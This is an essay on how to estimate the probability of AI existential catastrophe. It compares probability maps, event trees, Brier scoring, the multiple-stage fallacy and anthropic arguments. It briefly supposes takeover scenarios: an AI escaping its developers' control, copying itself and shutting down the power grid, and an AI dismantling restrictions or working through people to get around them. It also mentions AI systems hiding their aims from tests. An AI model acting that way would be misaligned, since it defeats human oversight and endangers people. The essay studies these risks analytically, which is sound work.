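# Explicit Probability Maps and Informal Argument in Reasoning about AI Risk

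## Two ways of reasoning about AI catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence could cause one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability at 0.1% and a group of worried participants put it at 25%. No such catastrophe has happened, so people have to judge the risk by reasoning rather than by counting past cases.

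Some people reason about AI catastrophe using a *probability map*, a written set of scenarios or claims, each with a probability, and stated rules that combine them into an overall figure. Others rely on *informal argument*, prose reasoning that reaches a judgement without assigning and combining probabilities step by step. It is an open question whether probability maps produce better judgements than informal argument, or only more precise-looking ones.

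### A small map, and the same thoughts in prose

Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. She divides the future into three cases that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance of catastrophe within it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AI far more capable than themselves and lose control of it | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
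| People build such AI and keep control of it, though some may misuse it | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Nobody builds such AI; pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers remain | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.5% |

The total comes from multiplying along each row and adding up the last column. Anyone can then change an estimate and see how much the total changes. Doubling the 30% in the top row raises the total from 8.5% to 14.5%, while doubling the 2% in the bottom row raises it only to 9.5%. Two people whose estimates for pandemics and nuclear war differ by a factor of two therefore have little need to resolve that disagreement.

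The same person might have written this instead:

> We may well not build machines much cleverer than ourselves this century, and if we don't, the old dangers are real but small. If we do build them, we will more likely than not keep control of them, though somebody could still put them to terrible use. I worry about the case where we lose control. We might recover even then, but the odds would be worse than any we have faced. On the whole I think the danger is serious.

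The paragraph is consistent with the table, but a reader who disagrees with the paragraph cannot tell whether "serious" means 2% or 40%, or which sentence to dispute to change the conclusion. The table has a different weakness, which is that its author had to put a number in every cell, including cells she had hardly thought about, so the 5% may have no more support than the word "small".

### From a bare number to a simulation

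Much reasoning about AI risk falls between that paragraph and that table. The shortest form is a bare number, which people in the field call p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes from AI and notes that no standard method exists for calculating it.

Lohn objects that a bare number conflates several questions, and illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six faces; one has a star and two are blank. A third of those faces have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. But you know of only one star among the six faces, and there could be as many as four. 1/3, 1/6 and 4/6 are all defensible because they answer different questions. On Lohn's account, a person who says 25% about AI may have firm grounds for assigning 25% to catastrophe and 75% to safety. Or she may have almost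 no evidence, and assign 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety and the rest to ignorance.

A numbered argument, by contrast, has structure but no probabilities. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise sets out a sceptical argument premise by premise, and questions the step from "we should reduce human frailty" to "we need not study doomsday scenarios". This layout shows critics which premises and steps they could challenge, but not how much a successful challenge would weaken the conclusion.

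Cappelen and colleagues then turn their two premises into a map. Humanity perishes only if four protections all fail: scientific barriers to powerful AI, a ban on building it, AI goals that leave people alone, and human oversight that catches dangerous systems. They multiply the chance that each protection fails, assuming that the earlier ones have already failed. If each has an even chance of working, the total is 6.25%. If each works only one time in ten, it is about 66%; if each works nine times in ten, it is one in ten thousand. The pessimist and the optimist in this example differ by a factor of 9 at every step and by a factor of 6,561 at the end. (The paper attaches that last factor to the chance of survival, which is a slip. The two chances of survival, about 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of three. Readers can catch the mistake because the authors print their inputs.)

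Engineers call this kind of forward-branching map an event tree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts when a company releases a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages. The tree then branches on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Each path ends in an outcome, ranging from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

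Trees become awkward when one cause affects several branches. Say a company rushes half of its releases, and testing and monitoring each fail in 60% of rushed releases and 10% of the others. Each fails 35% of the time overall, and multiplying 35% by 35% would give about a 12% chance that both fail in a given release. The true figure is 18.5%, because rushing makes both failures more likely in the same releases. A *Bayesian network* handles this by drawing each factor as a node and each dependence as an arrow, and giving every node probabilities that vary with the nodes pointing to it.

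In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the analyst enters a range of values for each input instead of a single figure, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times and records the totals. If the 30% in the invented map could be anything from 10% to 50%, the total runs from 4.5% to 12.5%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out its scenarios as a Bayesian network and runs a Monte Carlo simulation on it. Sampling does not correct bad inputs, and Touzet and colleagues apply the warning "garbage in, garbage out" to the method.

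### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

Every figure in these maps is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Many are also *conditional probabilities*, the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The probability of A given B is written P(A | B) and equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). It can differ greatly from P(B | A). In the invented map, the probability of catastrophe given loss of control is 30%, while the probability of loss of control given catastrophe is 6.0 divided by 8.5, or about 71%.

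One way to test a person's credences is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the things a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Another is the *Brier score*. *Brier score composition a mini tutorial* (van Gelder, 2015) explains it as the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here are five invented forecasts.

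| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| 70% | happened (1) | 0.09 |
| 70% | did not happen (0) | 0.49 |
| 20% | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |
| 10% | did not happen (0) | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.128 |

A forecaster who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Answering 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated on this set, since two of the five events happened, but would still score a poor 0.24. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score rewards both calibration and that ability. It also rewards honesty, because if your credence is *p* and you announce *q*, your expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

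These methods don't work directly on an existential catastrophe. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens, they score 0.01 and 0.000001. Both scores look excellent because both people thought this outcome far more likely. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. Calibration also can't be measured from a single forecast, because it is a property of a batch of forecasts.

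In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions shows how far to trust their estimate of AI risk. First, skill may not carry over from one subject to another. If someone with a good record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that would give us no reason to expect aliens. Second, track records reveal very little about errors on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

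That figure is so high largely because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the number needed would fall to about a hundred thousand, which is still impractical. The figure also concerns probabilities below 1%. A few dozen shared questions would usually be enough to detect a forecaster who habitually says 20% when 5% is right. The objection about rare events is therefore strongest against attempts to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. The doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over applies to every estimate of AI catastrophe, large or small.

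### Anthropic reasoning and decision theory

*Anthropic reasoning* is inference that allows for the fact that only observers placed as we are could have seen our evidence. For example, humanity's survival so far may be weaker evidence that extinction-level disasters are rare than it seems, because we could not have observed our own extinction. How much weaker is disputed, and the two best-known rules, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, differ on whether a hypothesis becomes more credible merely because it contains more observers. Anthropic reasoning is relevant to AI through the "Great Filter", the hypothesis that something destroys most advanced civilisations before they colonise much of space. Cappelen and colleagues remark that their analysis may bear on this hypothesis. If AI is usually what destroys them, the lack of visible alien civilisations is a bad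 sign for us, although an AI that outlived its makers might be expected to spread through space in their place.

*Decision theory* studies what makes a choice rational. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility: for each act, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability if you perform the act, then add the results. Causal and evidential decision theory interpret "if you perform the act" differently. In *causal decision theory*, you weigh what your act causes, while in *evidential decision theory*, you weigh what it is evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both.

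Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. By evidential reasoning, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. By causal reasoning, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whether or not the money is already in place. The encyclopedia entry defends the causal answer. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the opposing argument that defenders of the causal theory must accept that rational people sometimes choose an act they find less desirable than one they could have chosen.

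Real decisions can have the same structure. Suppose two isolated prisoners think exactly alike. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet each one's choice is strong evidence of what the other will choose. Identical copies of a program are in much the same position. Some people hope that intelligent machines would therefore converge on cooperation, even with us. Carlsmith (2021) mentions this idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* but thinks it unwise to depend on it where AI systems are much more powerful than humans. Decision theory also has a simpler role, which is to get from a probability of catastrophe to a view about what to do.

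### Accuracy, clarity and better decisions

Probability maps might be more accurate than informal argument, make disagreement clearer, or lead to better decisions. These are separate claims that need separate evidence, but people arguing about maps often defend one with evidence for another.

Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to quantify risk because numbers make scenarios easier to compare, show at which step AI adds most to the danger, help rank further research, and let analysts state how confident they are. But they expressly do not claim that quantitative techniques are more accurate, and they warn that people give figures too much weight.

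Carlsmith put probabilities on a six-step argument for AI catastrophe mainly to make the reasoning clearer. He asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly and offered them as an aid to productive disagreement. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns his argument into an interactive model with sliders and cites a precedent. For decades, environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies fought over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After analysts introduced a model, 20 of 22 organisations backed the same plan. This is the modellers' own account, in an article that also recommends the software they used, and a choice about oil platforms is far more concrete than the fate of humanity. The article also reports that some reviewers of Carlsmith's argument left cells blank because they were reluctant to accept his way of dividing the problem. Even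 if people agree, they may all have accepted the same wrong input.

Whether a probability map improves a decision depends on the probability at which the decision would change. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth, without predicting the probability itself. If the answer were 1%, then 8.5% and 14.5% would call for the same action, and a crude map or a good paragraph would be enough. With a threshold of 10%, the right action would depend on which of the two figures was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, but they criticize its use in public decisions. They argue that a government that restricts, say, the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the people burdened by the restriction, and that a numerical guess cannot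 provide one. That objection would apply even if the guess happened to be right.

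## What probability theory says about splitting an argument into steps

Two rules hold every probability map together. The *product rule* covers a chain of steps that must all happen. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The *law of total probability* covers a set of cases that don't overlap and leave nothing out. For two cases, B and not-B:

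P(X) = P(X | B) × P(B) + P(X | not B) × P(not B)

The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) calls the first method multiplicative decomposition and the second additive decomposition. A single map can use both.

Both rules are theorems, so they hold however you split the question. A person with consistent credences would get the same answer by multiplying the probabilities of her steps as by judging the whole at once. If she says 20% for the whole but her steps multiply to 4%, her credences contradict each other. The formal case for maps is that writing down the steps can expose contradictions she might otherwise never notice.

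### Contradictions that a map exposes

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), a defence of estimating in steps, gives the example of someone who puts the chance that her country goes to war at 50%. Asked about particular enemies, she says 50% for war with Russia and 50% for war with China. The chance of at least one of these wars is 50% plus 50% minus the chance of both. That comes to 50% only if the two wars always happen together. If they are independent, the chance is 75%.

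People can also contradict themselves by judging a chain of events more probable than one of its steps. A conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part, but a detailed story often sounds more likely than a bare claim. "An AI system escapes its developers' control, copies itself across the internet and shuts down the power grid" may feel more believable than "an AI system shuts down the power grid" because it supplies a cause and a sequence. The longer story is less probable because it describes only one of the ways an AI system could shut down the grid. Similarly, it is inconsistent to give 30% to a catastrophe caused by vastly superhuman AI this century and 20% to such AI arriving by then.

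If six claims, taken one at a time, each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true can be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 40% if no two claims can be false together, and 90% if the claims are either all true or all false. Only judgements about how the claims depend on each other can narrow this range.

The person with contradictory numbers can't use any of this to decide which one to change. She could make her credences consistent and still be badly wrong.

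### How errors grow along a chain

Small changes to each step make large changes to the product.

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

If one person assigns 80% to each of six steps and another assigns 90%, they would hardly call the difference at any single step a disagreement, yet their overall probabilities are 26% and 53%. With twelve steps, the overall probabilities differ by a factor of about four.

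Errors in the estimates distort the product more when they share a cause. If all six estimates in a six-step chain are 10% too high, the product is 77% too high. If three are 10% too high and three are 10% too low, the product is only 3% too low. When each error is independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance that all six go in the same direction is 1 in 32. On a logarithmic scale, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps if the errors share a cause, but typically with the square root of that number if they are independent. Over 24 steps, a shared 10% overestimate inflates the product almost tenfold, while independent errors of that size typically change it by a factor of about 1.6.

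Election forecasters run into the same problem. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) adapted models of disease to voting and simulated the 2016 US presidential race. When the simulations let errors vary independently from state to state, Donald Trump seldom won, because the polls would have had to underestimate him in many states at once. When the errors could move together, his chances improved. An early version of the model had linked the wrong states because of a mistake in a data file. Correcting it gave similar results, which suggests that whether states shared errors mattered more than which states shared them.

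In a map of AI risk, one person usually supplies all the numbers. If she overestimates how fast AI will improve, that error may affect every row. Dividing the rows among several people helps only if they don't all rely on the same mistaken belief.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article describing six "stages of doom" that Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, which he eventually did. The stages started with a "free-for-all" and finished with an "endgame" in which party leaders might try to stop him. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* explains that multiplying six probabilities of 0.5 gives 0.0156, or a little under 2%.

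Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats this as a typical case of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which you list stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them to get a small number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry that quotes him, objects that you can do this to almost any proposition, including ones that turn out to be true.

The first mistake on Arbital's list is to multiply plain probabilities where the product rule requires conditional ones. Suppose a candidate faces six stages, and you think he is equally likely to be strong, and certain to pass every stage, or weak, with a 60% chance at each. His chance of passing the first stage is 80%. If you use 80% for all six stages and multiply, you get a 26% chance that he passes them all. The correct figure is 52%, the average of 100% and 4.7% (the weak candidate's chance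 of passing all six). Each stage he passes is evidence that he is strong, so his chance of passing the next one should rise: 80%, 85%, 89%, 93%, 95%, 97%.

Knowing the rule may not be enough. Arbital's entry concedes that Silver understood conditional probability, but people learn less from imagining that a surprising thing has happened than from seeing it happen. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's numbers implied 25%.

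People also avoid extreme numbers. To reach the market's figure, a forecaster would have needed to assign about 80% to winning enough delegates and 90% to surviving the convention. Anyone who has read about overconfidence may be reluctant to write 90%. But if a person won't go above 80% for any step, whoever draws up the list can make her total as low as he likes by dividing the argument into more steps, and a motivated sceptic has an incentive to do so. Yudkowsky calls the method "a doomed methodology" and advises giving it up altogether.

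The Silver case is weaker evidence for that advice than it looks. A single nomination can't show that 2% was wrong, because unlikely things do happen. The market price in March also reflected how comfortably Trump had passed four stages, not only that he had passed them. And even if Silver had given Trump a 75% chance of passing both of the last two stages, his total would have risen only to 4.7%. In his post-mortem, which *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes, he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. An estimate of 70% at each stage would have given 12%. On that account, most of the error was in the early stages, where he didn't have to imagine a string of surprises.

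*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) applies Silver's reasoning to all 17 candidates, a simple consistency check that might have alerted him to a problem. If each had about a 2% chance, the chances would add up to roughly a third, although somebody had to win. An average candidate's chance was about 6%, and Trump was leading in the polls. The check isn't conclusive, since some of Silver's stages were specific to Trump. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam also question his assumption that losing any one stage would end a candidate's chances. If the nomination were an even bet whatever happened at the earlier stages, Trump's chance would be 50%. Their main objection is that Silver ignored dependence between stages, since getting through one makes a candidate more likely to get through the others. They argue that this effect can be strong enough to completely dominate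 the result. With even odds at each stage taken alone, the chance of passing all six is under 2% if the stages are independent, and it would rise to 50% in the extreme case where passing one guaranteed passing the rest.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use the same layout in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied a chain of probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, and got 0.4%. Because of that conditioning, the first objection on Arbital's list doesn't seem to apply. But they wrote that a total above 10% would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high. If Yudkowsky is right about how people treat extreme numbers, that feeling is poor evidence. In a chain of ten steps, a total of 10% requires an average of only about 79% per step.

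### The steps remain when nobody writes them down

Yudkowsky had also criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had exceeded a threshold he had fixed in advance. He did accept that it is hard to fully absorb a series of imagined surprises, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first attempt had also contained so many catch-all categories that failure "for other reasons" came to 75%, the kind of inflation Yudkowsky warned about. Because he had written the numbers out, readers could point out the fault, and he corrected it.

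His broader defence is that a *holistic estimate*, a single number for the whole question, still depends on every step, even though the person giving it doesn't multiply the steps together. If success needs six things to go right, someone who puts it at 90% is committed to an average of about 98% per step, whether or not she has thought about any of them. She may have good grounds for that, but if she doesn't, she is unlikely to find out by consulting her overall impression again.

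Kaufman's example of successful multiplication is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people get through each step on the way to a sale and multiplies the shares. He reports that this does much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count how many people drop out at each step, and nobody has such counts for AI catastrophe. The example supports multiplication when the inputs are good, but it takes experiments to find out whether people's inputs are good enough. In one small test of 100 questions, niplav found that GPT-4 scored better with multiplied forecasts, despite expecting them to do worse. Carlsmith discussed the worry about chains in relation to his own six-step argument.

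A mismatch between the two kinds of estimate is useful. If the steps multiply to 2% but the forecaster's overall impression is 15%, she can look for a step to which she gave too low a probability, a dependence between steps that she missed, or a reason to distrust her impression. Someone who followed Yudkowsky's advice would never see the mismatch.

### Routes that the list leaves out

A chain of steps gives the probability of one route to an outcome. If there are other routes, the outcome is more probable than the chain implies, even when every number in the chain is correct. Trump never faced the convention fight that was supposed to be his sixth stage, because he won enough delegates in the fifth. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning a majority outright, and a 50% chance at the convention if he doesn't. His chance of the nomination is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. A map that treats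 both the majority and a convention win as required steps gives 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

Risk analysts have long recognised that a list of scenarios may be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequences, and they extend the definition to deal with completeness. An analyst can add a scenario for "everything else", which formally restores the law of total probability. But she has to assign it a probability without knowing what it contains, so that probability is as holistic a judgement as any in an informal argument.

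Lists of routes can also mislead in the other direction. Ten routes to catastrophe at 5% each add up to 50%, but that is the chance of catastrophe by at least one route only if no two can happen together. If the routes are independent, the chance is 40%, and if they all depend on the same event, it may be as low as 5%. A writer who says that disaster could happen in many ways, without adding up any probabilities, invites readers to make the same mistake.

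The choice of which outcome to treat as a chain can matter more than any single input. Suppose someone never gives any step more than 70%. If six steps must all happen for catastrophe, she gets at most 12% for catastrophe, but if six steps must all happen for survival, she gets at most 12% for survival and therefore at least 88% for catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues made catastrophe the chain, with four protections that must all fail. A critic who thinks of a fifth protection can lower their total, and one who thinks that humanity must get through several dangerous periods in a row can redraw the map with survival as the chain. Drawing the map both ways is a useful check. If the two totals differ greatly, at least one set of inputs depends more on the layout than on the evidence.

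### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the errors have been in the numbers or the list. The reasoning that produced them may also be unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what you should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. By the law of total probability, the figure you want is:

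P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument looks very solid and you think there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and that if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first term is about one in a billion. The second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

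Ord and colleagues use retraction rates to argue that a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw isn't a harsh estimate for a published argument. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. Based on a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers with serious flaws may also never be retracted.

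"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible faults in an argument into three kinds: faults in the background theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating, which is a failure of theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory but had left one reaction out of their model. The usual distinction between doubt about a model and doubt about its inputs leaves out miscalculation and can also leave out failures of theory.

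The paper's main test case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would produce a dangerous particle at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. The second term would then exceed the published estimate if the chance of disaster given a mistake were only about one in a million. After the collider had been running for five years, researchers found a flaw in the safety case concerning anthropic reasoning.

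Smaller published figures make the problem worse. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. A first term that small is negligible in any practical calculation, so the answer depends entirely on how far you trust the argument.

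The weak point in Ord and colleagues' reasoning is P(X | flawed), and they acknowledge that hardly anyone knows what value to give it. If a safety argument is flawed, you are left with whatever probability you would have given the catastrophe without it. If that was also one in a billion, the flaw makes no difference. Their thousandfold increase depends on their choice of one in a thousand. The formula does show that anyone who quotes one in a billion needs a second, independent reason to think the catastrophe improbable. The collider's defenders offered something like this on black holes, with each argument covering some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that black holes that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars under bombardment by cosmic rays would still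 rule out a rapid disaster.

Ord and colleagues also apply this point to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance raises a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The correction matters most when the published figure is tiny. If the figure is 10%, they note, a small chance of error might move it only to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, so the thousandfold jumps of the collider case won't usually occur. But the arguments about AI are also much shakier than the physics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for example, put the probability of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%. A reader who sees a 10% chance that their chain of steps is badly drawn, and who would put the probability at 10% without it,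 should arrive at about 1.4%. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the case where the chain fails, which she has estimated by judgement, without a probability map. She could draw a map for that case, but it might be flawed too, so at some point anyone who uses a probability map has to make a holistic estimate of how far to trust it.

### Whether evidence can settle the number

A stronger objection, from 2026, is that ordinary evidence can never determine the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. It relies on Bayes's rule, under which your odds between two views after seeing some evidence equal your odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80% on one view and 2% on a rival view. Ann gives the first view 90% of her credence and Ben gives it 10%,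 so Ann's overall estimate is 72% and Ben's is 10%. If both views predict everything that happens before a catastrophe equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Ann and Ben could watch AI develop for decades without their estimates getting any closer, because the estimates would still depend on the view each favored at the start.

The same event may even increase their disagreement. If an AI system finds many unknown security holes in software, Ann could see a sign of dangerous ability while Ben sees a tool for defenders. The catastrophe is also hard to define. Whether humanity has *permanently* lost its prospects depends on the whole of the future, and no finite stretch of history, real or simulated, can rule out a later recovery. Any workable test for "permanent loss" will therefore misclassify some futures, and people with different frameworks may choose tests that classify the same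 future differently.

One reply is an analogy in which the inhabitants of a planet that no large object has ever struck see something the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They have no record of such a collision, but it would be absurd for them to call the danger unknowable, because they know physics and geology. People who argue about AI likewise draw on what they know of algorithms, economics and politics, and there is a great deal of evidence about all of these.

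A defender of the objection accepts the meteor case but denies that AI is analogous. The inhabitants face an unprecedented event produced by a familiar mechanism. They have watched gravity act on other bodies, and each new sighting narrows the possible paths of this one. With AI, the mechanism is in dispute, and a large body of evidence won't help resolve the dispute unless some of it is more probable on one view than on the other.

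That answer is right about what kind of evidence is needed, but it doesn't show that such evidence is missing. The mathematical argument for deadlock assumes that the rival views predict the same observations with about the same probability. Whether actual views about AI fit that assumption is a factual question. Someone who expects AI systems to hide their aims and someone who expects oversight to work should make different predictions about what tests on less powerful systems will find. Either could revise their view after a failed prediction, but the revised view would get less credit than one that predicted the result beforehand. If the evidence came to favour Ben's view by ten to one, Ann's figure would drop from 72% to 39% and Ben's from 10% to 3%, which would still leave them far apart.

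The objection comes with a proposal that this criticism does not refute. Rival camps should agree in advance on some observable event that would precede a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower everyone's estimate. A map is clearly better than prose for this, because Ann and Ben can put their two views in the first column and see that they agree on the 80% and the 2% and differ only over the weights.

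### Whether a formal model can settle the argument

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, doubt that it is feasible to avoid guesswork by building a mathematical model of the danger and working out what happens in it. They take no position on whether almost any goal will lead to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme, but they ask what a model would have to contain to test a standard argument for that hypothesis.

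They explain the method with an example. Alice has aimed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. To be useful for judging Bob's argument, a model must include the Moon's motion, but it can be inaccurate in many other ways.

The argument about AI has four parts. People will specify their values imperfectly. An AI with an imperfect goal will have reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Taken far enough, this kills everyone. And restrictions on a sufficiently powerful AI will fail, because it can work through people and institutions, build copies or tools, dismantle the restrictions, or do something its designers never foresaw. To test this argument, a model must allow extinction as an outcome, let the AI modify almost anything, and include at least one of these four ways around restrictions. It also can't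 treat human concerns as basic building blocks, so a model in which the AI has two buttons marked "help" and "harm" wouldn't test the argument. A rigorous proof would require that experts can find the AI's near-optimal strategies in the model and show that they are near-optimal.

Each of the earlier requirements seems to make that last one harder to meet. Experiments can't easily fill the gap, because they may require building the powerful AI whose danger is in question. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk of extinction by AI might be undetectable with existing scientific methods.

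They suggest that every adequate model might be too complex to analyse, but they don't prove it, and they say that a model nobody can solve could still be used for experiments. The hypothesis also assumes unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. The paper therefore gives reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove or refute the argument. But a probability map needs only credences, and people can hold reasonable credences about claims they can't prove.

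Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers might split the question into independent sub-problems and study each with a simpler model. This could go wrong if the sub-problems are not independent. Take an example where each of the first three parts of the argument has a 90% chance of holding, and each of the four ways round restrictions has a 50% chance of working. If those four are independent, at least one works 94% of the time, and the whole argument has a 68% chance of holding. If all four work or fail together, because the same feature of the AI or its surroundings decides them, the chance is 36%. Researchers could get each 50% right in four separate studies and still not know which total applies.

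## Anthropic arguments with the probabilities written out

In anthropic reasoning, two people can agree on every number in a probability map and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how to count themselves among the people it describes. Three well-known anthropic arguments, about doomsday, simulations and aliens, bear on humanity's prospects. People usually make them in prose, but each is short enough to write out as a calculation.

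### The doomsday argument

In prose, the argument starts from the roughly 100 billion people born so far. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, you are somewhere in the middle of everyone who will ever be born. If it spreads to other planets and lasts for millions of years, you are one of the very first people, which would be a remarkable coincidence. So, the argument goes, humanity will probably die out fairly soon.

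Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that you are the 100 billionth. Before considering this *birth rank*, you give the smaller total a probability of 5%. Mogensen (2019) works through the same problem in *Doomsday rings twice*, with totals half as large.

The argument relies on the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random draw from all the actual observers in your *reference class*, the group you count yourself as part of. Your chance of being the 100 billionth person is then 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is, a thousandfold difference. By Bayes's rule, prior odds of 5 to 95 for the smaller total become 5,000 to 95, which raises its probability from 5% to about 98%.

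Critics often reply with the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), which weights each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. The larger total contains a thousand times as many people, so before you look at your rank, the odds change from 5 : 95 to 5 : 95,000. Taking your rank into account then returns them to 5 : 95, so the smaller total's probability is again 5%.

Someone who can't decide between the two positions might give each half her credence and average the answers.

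| Prior for the smaller total | SSA alone | SIA, then birth rank | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 1% | 46% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% | 52% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 20% | 60% |

Everything you know about nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI enters this calculation through the prior. Multiplying the prior by twenty changes the SSA figure by less than nine points, while switching from one rule to the other changes the answer by 80 points or more. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of assumption, which is easy to miss when the argument is written in prose. A little credence in SSA is also enough to alarm someone who mostly accepts SIA. If she gives SSA 10%, her answer is 14%, almost three times her prior.

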